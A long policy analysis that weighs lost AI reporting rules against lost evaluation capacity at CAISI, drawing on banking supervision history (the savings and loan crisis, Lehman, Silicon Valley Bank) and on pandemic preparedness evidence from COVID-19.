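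The best case for the opposite ranking is that a reporting duty helps an agency build capacity. Somebody has to write the questions, read the answers and decide which ones matter, so the agency has to find or train people who can. The agency can also cite a legal duty when it asks Congress for money. On this view, repealing the duty is one reason the capacity was not built, so it makes no sense to weigh the two losses against each other as if they were separate. The argument is plausible, but the order's history gives it only modest support. In the almost 15 months the duty existed, the Commerce Department sent out one survey, and Congress did not raise the institute's budget.

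Rules also matter more when nobody can repair the damage. In two of Wasil and colleagues' three scenarios, the weights of a dangerous model get out, and no emergency team can bring them back. The researchers therefore want most of the effort in those cases to go into prevention, such as security requirements for developers and limits on releasing the most dangerous weights. These are forms of direct oversight, and a well-trained response team would be a poor substitute for them. But Biden's order only required companies to describe how they protected their weights, so the scenarios are better evidence for stronger rules than for the value of the ones Trump revoked.

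A sceptic can argue that neither loss mattered much. In January 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supported the institute, judged that the repeal's immediate impact was limited. The testing agreements continued, and CAISI kept its funding. The draft federal rule would not have revealed the Hugging Face attack or the access to Australia's Medicare portal any sooner, and a few dozen more evaluators at CAISI might not have prevented either. But two incidents are too few to settle the question, especially as neither was a catastrophe. The sceptic's argument also covers only what the turn changed, and a country can be dangerously unprepared even if one president's policy added little to the danger.

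The evidence so far favours a limited version of the claim. If the earlier path had continued, the government would have had regular reports and some officials who had learned to read them. The turn deprived it of both. People who agree on this can still disagree about whether the loss of rules or of capacity mattered more, depending on whether they count the officials' knowledge as oversight or preparedness. Showing that capacity was clearly the larger loss would take further evidence, most likely about the experts who left. If the change in AI policy drove most of them out, and many had skills that would help in an emergency, then the capacity lost was much larger than anything an unfinished reporting rule provided.

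Investigators could test this with personnel records by comparing the share of AI specialists who left each agency with the share of other technical staff of similar seniority who left it in the same months. Similar rates would point to the general cuts, while a much higher rate among the AI specialists would point to the change in AI policy. The records should also show who resigned, who took a buyout and who was dismissed.

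The Commerce Department's files on its January 2024 survey would help measure the value of the lost duty. If officials used the answers to plan tests or warn other agencies, the duty was already improving preparedness. If nobody read them, the department lacked the staff to benefit from the rule, and five more rounds of notices would have added little.

Future incidents will allow a more direct comparison, because California now requires companies to report incidents but has no large testing institute, while Britain has a large institute but no comparable requirement. When a model causes an incident that concerns both governments, investigators can check which one learned of it first and which one understood it.

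## What do banking crises show about lost supervisors and missing powers?

American banking offers evidence that is not yet available for AI. Bank overseers have lost rules, staff and legal powers at different times, and investigators could measure the damage in the crises that followed. Bankers distinguish between regulation, which is the rules, and supervision, which is the work of visiting banks, judging the quality of their loans and pressing managers to fix problems. Supervisors also check on banks in ordinary years, so they are not a pure case of preparedness. But an agency that loses them loses staff and information it would need in an emergency, even if every rule stays in force.

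### Savings and loans: looser rules and too few examiners

Savings and loan associations (S&Ls, or thrifts) took deposits and lent the money as long-term mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates soared around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, 415 were insolvent if intangible assets such as goodwill are excluded. This count comes from *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at ordinary banks.

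Congress and the regulators responded by loosening the rules. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 allowed S&Ls to make riskier loans to property developers, eventually for the full appraised value of a project. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated the industry, cut the capital S&Ls had to hold from 5 per cent of insured deposits to 3 per cent. It also relaxed its accounting rules, which made weak firms look stronger. Congress raised the limit on deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, so depositors had less reason to care what an S&L did with their money.

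The Bank Board was poorly equipped to supervise the S&Ls it had deregulated. In 1984 it paid its examiners an average of $24,775, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC and $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and S&Ls hired away its experienced examiners. A government-wide hiring freeze in 1980 and 1981 made the shortage worse. In California, which had some of the loosest rules, the state's supervisory staff fell from 178 in 1978 to 44 in 1983, as large S&Ls switched to federal charters and stopped paying state fees.

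The clearest national counts of examiners cover ordinary banks, not S&Ls. Between 1979 and 1984, the FDIC's field staff fell from 1,713 to 1,389, according to the FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*. At the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, the number fell from 2,151 to 1,722. Both agencies had frozen hiring, partly because they expected computer analysis of banks' reports to replace some visits and partly because Presidents Carter and Reagan wanted a smaller government. As in 2025, a general drive to shrink the workforce caused part of the loss. The number of problem banks rose from 217 in 1980 to 1,140 in 1985. The agencies started hiring again, but an examiner takes three to five years to train, and from 1986 to 1992 about half of the FDIC's supervisory staff were assistants with less than three years' experience.

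The government also lacked the money to close failed S&Ls. A separate fund, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, insured their deposits. A national commission later estimated that closing all the insolvent S&Ls in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, roughly four times the fund's reserves. Most stayed open, and many used insured deposits to grow and to speculate in property.

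| End of year | Insolvent S&Ls | Their assets | Insurance fund's reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 43 | $0.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 1982 | 415 | $220.0 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 1984 | 695 | $360.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 1986 | 672 | $343.1 billion | −$6.3 billion |
| 1988 | 508 | $297.3 billion | −$75.0 billion |

The fund was insolvent by the end of 1986, but Congress provided enough money for a full clean-up only in 1989 and later. Between 1986 and 1995, 1,043 S&Ls failed. Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, put the final cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the industry the rest.

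Delay can't explain the whole increase from $25 billion. The commission's figure was a rough estimate that assumed the debts of insolvent S&Ls exceeded their assets by 10 per cent, and falling property prices later ruined firms that had been sound in 1983. But mutual savings banks started the decade with much the same interest-rate losses, and their failures cost far less. Their insurer, the FDIC, had the money to close failing banks and tightly controlled those it allowed to continue. The comparison comes from the FDIC, which is praising its own work, but the difference in cost is too large to be only a matter of presentation.

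Weak supervision also left officials unsure how bad the problem was. In August 1989 the government expected the main clean-up to cost $50 billion. By June 1991 its estimate was between $100 billion and $160 billion. Curry and Shibut attribute the underestimate partly to outdated and unreliable financial reports, which resulted from infrequent examinations and lax accounting.

Yet examiners often knew about the problems before thrifts failed. The GAO's *Thrift Failures* (1989) reviewed 26 failed thrifts that accounted for more than half of the insurance fund's estimated losses from failures between January 1985 and September 1987. Examiners had documented serious problems at these thrifts for long periods, in some cases five years or more. Managers often ignored the warnings and broke written agreements with regulators. The auditors deliberately chose costly failures, so their sample can't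 show how many problems examiners missed elsewhere, but it does show that more examiners would have achieved little without someone willing and able to act on their reports. Through 1984 the Bank Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers, and it avoided cases that a thrift might contest.

### The office that moved to Dallas

The national story combines looser rules with weaker supervision, so it can't show how much damage each did. Comparing well-supervised banks with poorly supervised ones can also mislead, because supervisors may watch risky banks more closely, and a bad economy can make banks riskier while also reducing supervision (Manela 2018). Measuring the effect of supervision requires a case where supervisors were lost for reasons unrelated to the banks.

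That happened in September 1983, when the Bank Board's regional office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. The main official reason was better transport, including a major airport. The move took place within a few months of its approval, and the relocation packages were poor. Of the 48 employees in the supervision division, 37 resigned, including its chief. Only two of those who remained were field supervisors, and they split responsibility for almost 500 S&Ls across 550,000 square miles. Later in the crisis, supervisors normally had no more than three S&Ls each.

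The move also disrupted the work of the examiners, who checked the S&Ls' books and worked for Washington, though fewer of them left. Examinations per S&L fell by 28 per cent, and many of those that remained lasted less than a day. At the end of 1983 the White House budget office ordered staff cuts, which discouraged recruitment. Normal scrutiny returned only in 1986, when the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week campaign.

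Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used the move as a natural experiment. They compared federally chartered S&Ls in the district with those in the rest of the country, because both groups followed the same federal rules. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, works like this:

Effect = (change in the Dallas district) − (change in the other districts)

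The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected S&Ls everywhere, such as a national fall in interest rates. The method assumes that without the relocation the two groups would have moved in parallel, as they had in the year before it. For each S&L, Kandrac and Schlusche measured the share of assets in commercial property loans, loans for buying and developing land, and subsidiaries that could do business forbidden to the S&L itself.

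After the move, that share rose by about 5 percentage points more in the Dallas district than elsewhere. The average effect was about 3.5 points after adjusting for local economic conditions and differences between the S&Ls, and it grew to more than 7 points by the end of 1985. S&Ls at the time had average regulatory capital of only about 3.5 per cent of assets, so modest losses on the extra loans could make many of them insolvent.

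The affected S&Ls also grew 15 to 21 per cent more than other S&Ls. Their reported capital improved slightly, but only because they relied more on accounting devices. Without these devices, their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to other S&Ls. The increase in risk-taking stopped when the outside supervisors arrived in 1986.

The obvious rival explanation is the oil boom and bust, which hit Texas and Louisiana hard. Kandrac and Schlusche tested it in several ways. S&Ls in Arkansas, where oil mattered little, took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Leaving out Texas barely changed the main result. Ordinary banks in the Dallas district that were similar to the S&Ls but had different supervisors showed no comparable rise in risky lending, although a regional property boom should have affected them too.

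To estimate the effect on failures, Kandrac and Schlusche measured how much each kind of risk raised the chance of failure among S&Ls in other districts, then applied those results to the extra risk in the Dallas district. They estimated that the extra risk raised the odds of failure by 30 per cent, which would add 5 percentage points to a failure rate of 26 per cent. That would mean about 24 additional failures, at a cost to the insurance fund of about $5.4 billion.

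The figure of 24 failures is a calculation, so it doesn't identify which firms closed because the supervisors had gone. The evidence on the cost of each failure is more direct. After adjustments, closing an S&L in the Dallas district cost the fund more than closing one elsewhere, by about 30 per cent of the failed firm's assets. Failed S&Ls there were also about three times as likely to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they closed. This evidence covers a longer and more turbulent period, up to 1990, so regional troubles are harder to rule out as the cause, although failed ordinary banks in the district were not clearly more expensive to close than those elsewhere.

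### What lost supervisors did and did not cost

The Dallas experiment is the closest test of the claim that losing government capacity is harmful in itself. The rules stayed the same, but supervisors left and the firms took more risk. The harm began before any emergency because supervisors had been restraining the firms they visited.

But the study can't show whether losing supervisors mattered more than loosening the rules. Congress had loosened the rules for every S&L shortly before the office moved, and the extra risk mostly took forms that the new laws allowed. The study therefore measures the effect of losing supervisors in an industry that had just been deregulated. The effect might have been smaller under the old, stricter rules, which gave S&Ls fewer ways to take risks.

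The estimated $5.4 billion is also only about 3.5 per cent of the national cost. The estimate covers one district and leaves out the extra expense of closing firms that would have failed anyway, but most of the national cost must still have come from other causes. These include the new lending powers, weak supervision elsewhere and the years in which the insurer couldn't afford to close insolvent firms.

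In their published article (2021), Kandrac and Schlusche call the lost oversight "supervision and examination" because the move reduced both. Examiners who could question managers visited the S&Ls less often, and officials received fewer of the facts in examination reports. The study can't show which loss mattered more, so it is an uncertain guide to CAISI, whose testing only gives officials facts.

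Supervision appears to have mattered more recently too. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found that banks that received more attention because they were among the largest in their supervisory district held less risky loans and were less sensitive to downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. This is relevant to the fear that closer oversight must hold an industry back, though banks already follow many rules and may cope with an extra supervisor more easily than a young company would.

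### The derivatives that officials could not see

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. By the 1990s large firms traded many of these contracts outside exchanges. In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency led by Brooksley Born, asked in a paper whether this market needed different rules. The paper contained no draft regulation.

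The Treasury Secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission objected publicly the same day. They worried that the questions would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. That autumn Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from making new rules for the market. In December 2000 it passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which put most private derivatives between large firms outside the agency's authority.

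The government mainly lost oversight it might have built, because officials gave up an early chance to learn about the market and perhaps require firms to report their trades. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported in 2011 that the face value of private derivatives rose from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008. Face value greatly overstates what firms could lose, but the growth gives an idea of how much business officials could not follow contract by contract.

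In September 2008 officials needed to know who would suffer if a large dealer failed, and no regulator had a full picture. The insurance group AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities and could not meet the resulting demands for cash. AIG did have a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (Kandrac and Schlusche 2017, earlier draft). The office, which had replaced the old Bank Board after the S&L crisis, had little experience with a global derivatives business.

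It is hard to say how much difference the CFTC's study would have made. Contracts that insured against defaults were a small part of the market in 1998, and the agency might have asked about them, received reassuring answers and moved on. Better information would not have prevented the losses on American mortgages, but it could have shown officials earlier that AIG had promised more than it could pay. The 2000 law had the benefit of settling doubts about whether courts would enforce the contracts. Congress could have provided that certainty and still required firms to report their trades, as it did in 2010.

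### Lehman Brothers and the power to close a giant

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. If an insured bank fails, the FDIC can take control of it, move its healthy business to a buyer or a temporary bank, and reopen it after the weekend. The FDIC had no such power over an investment bank. Officials could not find a private buyer in time, so they had to choose between public support and ordinary bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve's leaders said they could not legally lend to Lehman because it lacked enough collateral. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018), the economist Laurence Ball argues that Lehman had enough and that officials chose not to lend. If Ball is right, the missing power explains less of the outcome.

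Congress created the power in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, under the name of orderly liquidation authority. It works in stages:

1. For most firms, the boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC must each recommend action by a two-thirds vote. The securities regulator replaces the FDIC in the vote on a broker such as Lehman.
2. The Treasury Secretary consults the president and must find, among other things, that the firm is failing, that its bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private rescue is available.
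3. If the firm objects, a federal judge has 24 hours to review the two central findings, that the firm is a financial company and that it is failing.
4. The FDIC takes control, removes the managers responsible, and can move useful parts of the business to a temporary company. It can borrow from the Treasury to keep them running.
5. Shareholders lose first and creditors next. If the sale of the firm doesn't repay the Treasury, other large financial companies must make up the difference.

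In *The Orderly Liquidation of Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc. under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2011), the FDIC estimated that Lehman's ordinary unsecured creditors would have received 97 cents for each dollar they were owed if that law had been in force when Lehman failed. Estimates from the bankruptcy at the time were closer to 20 cents. In the FDIC's example, Lehman's bad assets lose about $40 billion. Shareholders and lower-ranking lenders absorb about $35 billion of that, leaving the other creditors with $5 billion in losses.

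The FDIC was estimating the value of a power it had just received, and its result depends heavily on the assumed loss. If the bad assets had lost $80 billion instead, the creditors' share would have been nine times as large. The FDIC also assumed that it would have had a cooperative buyer and months to study Lehman and prepare a sale, but in 2008 it had no role in supervising the firm. Lehman's creditors eventually recovered considerably more in bankruptcy than early estimates had indicated, so the gap was smaller than the FDIC's comparison implied.

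These objections weaken the 97-cent estimate more than they weaken the case for the power itself. The FDIC attributes much of the benefit to preparation, and Dodd-Frank also required large firms to write plans for their own failure. Regulators have little experience to check the estimate against, because they did not use the new power in its first 13 years. When several sizeable banks failed in 2023, the FDIC relied on its older powers over insured banks.

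### Silicon Valley Bank and a weekend of emergency tools

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company roughly tripled its assets in two years, to $211 billion at the end of 2021. The bank held many long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were above the insured limit. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

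The Federal Reserve published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* seven weeks later. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also faulted the rules and the supervisors.

A 2018 law raised the size at which banks automatically faced the strictest federal standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve then loosened its own requirements for banks between those sizes. The review estimated that under the earlier rules Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022. The bank would have had to act before the run to comply.

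From 2016 to 2022 the banking sector's assets grew by 37 per cent, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3 per cent. Staff told the reviewers that a policy change had encouraged them to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had noticed many of the weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them fast enough, much like the supervisors of the failed thrifts.

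Barr favoured stronger rules, while his predecessor Randal Quarles, who had overseen the loosening, denied that it had contributed to the failure. The review cannot settle the dispute because the rules and the supervisors' habits changed together and there was no unaffected district for comparison. The evidence also fits a third view, that supervisors had enough facts and authority in 2022 but acted too slowly.

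The emergency response was much faster. On Sunday 12 March the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that all depositors at the bank would have their money the next morning, including those above the insured limit. They used a legal exception that lets the FDIC spend more than its cheapest option requires when a failure threatens the wider system. The Federal Reserve also offered banks loans against government bonds at face value, so that banks wouldn't have to sell the bonds at a loss. Officials could act this quickly because the laws, the payment systems and people who had closed banks before were already in place. The rescue still cost the insurance fund billions of dollars, which large banks had to repay, and it gave wealthy depositors reason to expect similar protection next time.

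### What the Federal Reserve improvised in 2008

The strongest banking evidence against the need for purpose-made powers comes from 2008. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932, allowed the Federal Reserve to lend outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Fed had made no loans under this clause since the 1930s, but in March 2008 it used the clause to help JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. On 16 September, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Fed used it again to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

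Within weeks the Federal Reserve was also supporting the market for commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies use to pay wages and suppliers. One new programme held about $350 billion of this debt at its peak in January 2009. The Treasury guaranteed money market funds with money from a fund created in 1934 to stabilize the dollar's exchange rate. None of these schemes was ready when the crisis began. They helped to stop the panic, and the Federal Reserve got its money back with interest.

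This success counts against the claim that missing powers leave a government helpless. The Federal Reserve had to improvise with its legal powers, but it succeeded partly because it already employed economists, lawyers and traders who dealt with the affected markets every day, and because it could create the money it lent. An agency with the same legal clause but no such staff could not have designed a commercial paper programme in October 2008.

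Improvisation also gave officials no orderly way to close Lehman, because lending can only keep a firm open. They therefore rescued Bear Stearns and AIG, let Lehman go bankrupt, and had trouble explaining the difference to creditors and the public. Stretching an old power may also leave a government with less of it in the next crisis. In 2010 Congress responded to anger about the bailouts by narrowing section 13(3). To lend under it, the Federal Reserve now needs the Treasury Secretary's approval and must use programmes open to many borrowers, not save a single company.

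### From banks to AI developers

The comparison with AI is closest on staffing. The Bank Board lost examiners to the better-paying companies they examined, and CAISI may likewise lose evaluators to AI developers. Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank fell behind the bank's growth within two years, and AI models improve faster than the bank grew. The failures of the thrifts and Silicon Valley Bank also suggest that a larger CAISI would prevent little harm if no official had a duty to act on its findings.

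With the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models, as in the 2008 banking crisis, officials used an old law for a new purpose and got a quick result. But the legal basis mattered more in 2026, because the Commerce Department was restricting a company that objected, whereas the Federal Reserve had been lending to firms that wanted the money. The Lehman power shows that Congress can write an emergency procedure that takes only about a day and still includes named decision-makers, required findings and a judge's review.

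Bank-style supervision would be harder to apply to AI. Kandrac and Schlusche could measure the effect of lost supervisors in the Dallas experiment because S&Ls had to file standard financial reports and lenders had known for decades that construction loans fail more often than home mortgages. AI has no agreed measure like a capital ratio, and nobody has records of hundreds of failed frontier developers, so an evaluator may not know which signs of trouble to look for. More staff would help, but they would first have to research which signs matter, whereas the supervisors who came to Dallas in 1986 already knew how to examine an S&L.

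The government had also promised to pay back the S&Ls' depositors. That promise justified inspecting the firms, and its cost eventually forced Congress to act. No federal insurance fund pays when an AI model causes harm, so the losses fall on hospitals, software users and others, and may never be added up. Banking officials can also stop many panics with money, but money would not recover stolen model weights.

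Little Rock had had supervisors for decades before they left. They knew the local managers, had the authority to confront them, and were numerous enough that their absence changed how firms behaved. CAISI was little more than a year old when policy changed in 2025, had no such authority, and lost mainly the chance to grow. The Dallas figures are a better guide to what the United States would lose if CAISI's evaluators left now than to what it lost in 2025.

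## What do pandemics show about preparedness built, cut or never used?

Test laboratories, mask stockpiles and response plans are most useful once an outbreak has begun, whereas bank supervisors do much of their good in ordinary years. COVID-19 tested nearly every government at once, a few months after researchers had ranked 195 countries by how ready they were. We can therefore ask whether countries with more capacity did better, and whether the capacity the United States had given up beforehand was what it turned out to need.

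### Four American losses before 2020

After struggling to coordinate its response to Ebola, the Obama White House set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence within the National Security Council staff. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, dissolved it in May 2018, and its head left the government. Beth Cameron, who had led the directorate under Obama, argued in March 2020 that closing it had slowed the response to COVID-19. Tim Morrison, who ran the office that took over its work, replied that Bolton had merged it with the teams on arms control and weapons of mass destruction, and that the biodefence experts had kept working. Both accounts can be true, because the work continued but no senior White House official now worked only on pandemics.

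It is hard to show that this mattered much. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, learned of the outbreak in China on 30 December 2019, according to the majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022). The committee mainly criticized the administration for early actions that did not match the severity of the crisis. A senior official with a dedicated staff might have got laboratories and suppliers to start work in January, but nobody can show that the president would have listened.

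The case that ending PREDICT did harm is weaker. The US Agency for International Development had funded the programme since 2009 to look for dangerous viruses in wild animals and train laboratories abroad. Its second five-year term ended in September 2019, and the agency let it wind down while planning a successor. PREDICT had found many new coronaviruses but gave no warning of the one that causes Covid-19, so a few more months would probably have changed nothing. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and laboratories everywhere could then start designing tests.

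The missing masks did obvious harm, because hospitals ran short within weeks. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the government had given out about 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect medical staff, from the national stockpile. Neither the Obama nor the Trump administration replaced most of them. In March 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said that the country might need 3.5 billion in a severe pandemic year and had about 1 per cent of that. Replacing all 85 million would have added less than 2.5 per cent of the estimated need, so most of the shortfall was masks that the government had never bought.

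Between the early 2000s and 2020, the CDC's main preparedness grant to states and cities shrank by more than a quarter before adjusting for inflation, and the preparedness grant for hospitals shrank by almost half. Most of the decline came before 2017. It left health departments with fewer people to trace infections, though their general budgets were also falling and the two effects are difficult to separate. Congress still provided large sums in emergencies, including $5.4 billion for Ebola, according to a New York Times article that Pulse Uganda republished. One-off funding suits treatment and supplies better than permanent jobs, because health departments can't count on it to cover salaries in later years.

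### Crimson Contagion

The government had also rehearsed for a pandemic. Between January and August 2019, HHS ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion, which simulated an outbreak of a bird flu strain, H7N9, that passed easily between people. A presentation by the City of Chicago (2019), which took part, lists a tabletop discussion inside HHS in January, another with Chicago and Illinois in April, a seminar for federal agencies in May, and a four-day exercise in August. In the scenario, tourists carried the virus out of China. By the time officials declared a pandemic, 47 days after the first outbreak, they expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

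According to HuffPost, the New York Times reported that a draft assessment found the country unprepared and that the administration did little about many of the lessons. The first findings in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) concern legal authorities, funding and planning.

That report is dated January 2020, the month of the first confirmed American case. In the five months between the August exercise and the outbreak, officials could not have passed a law or rebuilt a stockpile, but they could have settled who would be in charge. The stronger criticism concerns the years before the exercise, because the Senate committee found that experts had warned about planning gaps for decades. GAO's *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021) describes joint plans that several departments had already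 written for major biological incidents. Like the examiners who documented the failing thrifts, the people who ran the exercise could identify problems but could not make anyone fix them.

### The best-prepared country in the world

The United States came first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which is the most awkward fact for people who believe in preparedness. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, produced the index with Johns Hopkins University and the research arm of *The Economist*. They scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, international commitments and exposure to political and other risks. The United States scored 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom came second.

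By the end of 2021 the United States had about 1.13 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years. That was 179 for every 100,000 people, close to Brazil's 187, according to *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*. Several countries, including Russia and Mexico, had much higher rates. But New Zealand had fewer deaths than in a normal year, according to *The Economist*'s estimates, used in *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*.

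Because one country's experience is weak evidence, researchers compared many. The largest early study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* by Bollyky, Hulland and the other COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. The researchers looked separately at how many people caught the virus and how many of those infected died. They first estimated what each country's figures would have been if factors that governments can't quickly change, such as age, income, altitude and season, had been average. Then they checked whether the adjusted figures varied with 12 measures of preparedness, seven of health-care capacity, and a set of political and social conditions.

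None of the preparedness measures had a meaningful link with adjusted infection or fatality rates. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored poorly on preparedness but kept both rates low. Trust had a much stronger link. If that link is causal, the world would have had about 13 per cent fewer infections had every country matched Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40 per cent fewer had every country matched its level of trust between people. Bollyky and colleagues suggest that people follow advice on masks and distancing when they believe their government and expect their neighbours to follow the advice too.

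The study cautions that comparing national averages can't show what caused what. The factors in its main model left about 61 per cent of the variation in infection rates unexplained. Trust between people also tends to be low where inequality and corruption are high, so trust may be a proxy for other factors. The designers of the preparedness scores meant them to help governments find gaps, not to predict death tolls.

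### Why later studies found a link

Many of the first comparisons of countries' preparedness and COVID-19 deaths used the deaths that governments reported. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared reported deaths up to July 2020 with two sets of preparedness scores and found that better-prepared countries tended to have more deaths, though the correlations were weak. These countries count their dead more thoroughly. They are also generally richer and have older populations, and older people are far more likely to die of COVID-19.

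Timing also matters. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) followed the main European Union countries and Britain through the pandemic. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a positive one here means better-prepared countries had higher death rates.

| Period | Correlation between preparedness score and death rate |
|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
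| July 2021 | −0.55 |

A likely explanation is that the virus reached rich, well-connected countries first and the rest of Europe later. Slower vaccination in some poorer countries may also explain much of the reversal. Either way, a study that ended in the summer of 2020 would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that continued for another year.

In 2023 Jorge Ledesma, an epidemiologist at Brown University, and colleagues published a study in *BMJ Global Health* that used excess deaths, which include deaths that governments missed. They compared each country's total with what one would expect from the ages of its people. After also allowing for income, they found that countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths. But this link appeared with only one set of estimates, and disappeared when they used those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*.

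*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that better-prepared countries recorded a larger share of their infections and deaths, which makes them look worse in a raw comparison. After the researchers corrected for this and for age, countries that scored 10 per cent higher on the preparedness index tended to have death rates about 10 per cent lower. Without the correction for age, they found no link between scores and deaths. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the institutions behind the study, helped to create the index and has an interest in its reputation.

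Age and poor record-keeping explain why Ledesma's results differ from the earliest studies. They don't fully explain the disagreement with Bollyky and colleagues, who had also adjusted for both. A better explanation may be the choice of outcome:

Deaths per person = infections per person × deaths per infection

Bollyky and colleagues tested the two parts on the right separately, while Ledesma's studies also tested the product on the left. If a high score reduced each part by 5 per cent, the death rate would fall by nearly 10 per cent, which is easier to detect than either smaller effect. Because Bollyky and colleagues were testing 28 factors, they also accepted a link only if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 0.18 per cent of the time, instead of the usual 5 per cent. This stricter standard protects against false findings but makes modest real effects easy to miss.

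The studies suggest that preparedness may have a modest average benefit, depending on how researchers estimate deaths. They also show that a high score does not protect a country by itself. The index could show that the United States had excellent laboratories and an emergency law for approving tests, but not whether they would work together in February 2020.

### Two tests authorized on the same day

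South Korea offers stronger evidence for preparedness, because we can trace particular reforms from one outbreak to the next. In May 2015 a businessman came home from the Gulf with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by a relative of the COVID-19 virus. He visited three hospitals before anyone suspected MERS. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022) reports that the outbreak reached 186 people, 153 of whom caught the disease from just five patients. Finding infected people a few days sooner would have prevented much of the outbreak.

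During South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak, the government's disease agency did all the testing at first. When it brought in commercial laboratories and hospitals that June, they had no approved test and had to use products sold only for research. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025) reports that a new legal procedure afterwards let regulators authorize unlicensed tests in an emergency, and a standing committee brought officials together with private experts. Officials first used the procedure for Zika in 2016. They took about 60 days to get tests authorized and private laboratories working then, and ten days for COVID-19.

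The United States already had a law of this kind, dating from 2004. According to Kim, only the United States and South Korea had one before the pandemic. Both governments authorized their first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020.

| 2020 | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | | The CDC laboratory developing the test asks for about 20 more staff |
| 20 January | First case | First case |
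| 28–29 January | The disease agency invites companies to submit tests and publishes its own method | |
| 4 February | Regulators authorize the first company's test | Regulators authorize the CDC's test |
| Early February | 47 medical institutions start testing on 7 February; national capacity rises from 2,000 to 20,000 a day | The CDC ships kits, and some public laboratories can't get them to work |
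| 20 February | Testing of about 9,000 members of a church in Daegu begins | The CDC is still looking for the fault |
| Late February | | The CDC releases a working kit |

The CDC's first COVID-19 test kit came from a laboratory with two or three scientists and a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). The laboratory researched MERS and similar diseases and had never been set up to manufacture test kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 people and got about 13, some of them part-time. The scientist then had to manage the project, take part in every stage, and find the fault when the kits failed.

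The CDC had people who knew how to do this work. Its influenza laboratory produces a test every year, and the lead scientist had asked mainly for that laboratory's staff. But the agency had no procedure for moving people between laboratories in an emergency, and some managers wanted to keep their own teams together. Space was also short. One laboratory made both the test chemicals and copies of viral material, which it normally kept apart, and investigators could not rule out that one had contaminated the other.

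The CDC made matters worse by sending out test kits before it had finished checking their quality. KQED's *CDC Report* describes an internal review that found officials knew the kits had a high failure rate and released them anyway, a poor decision that twenty more staff might not have prevented.

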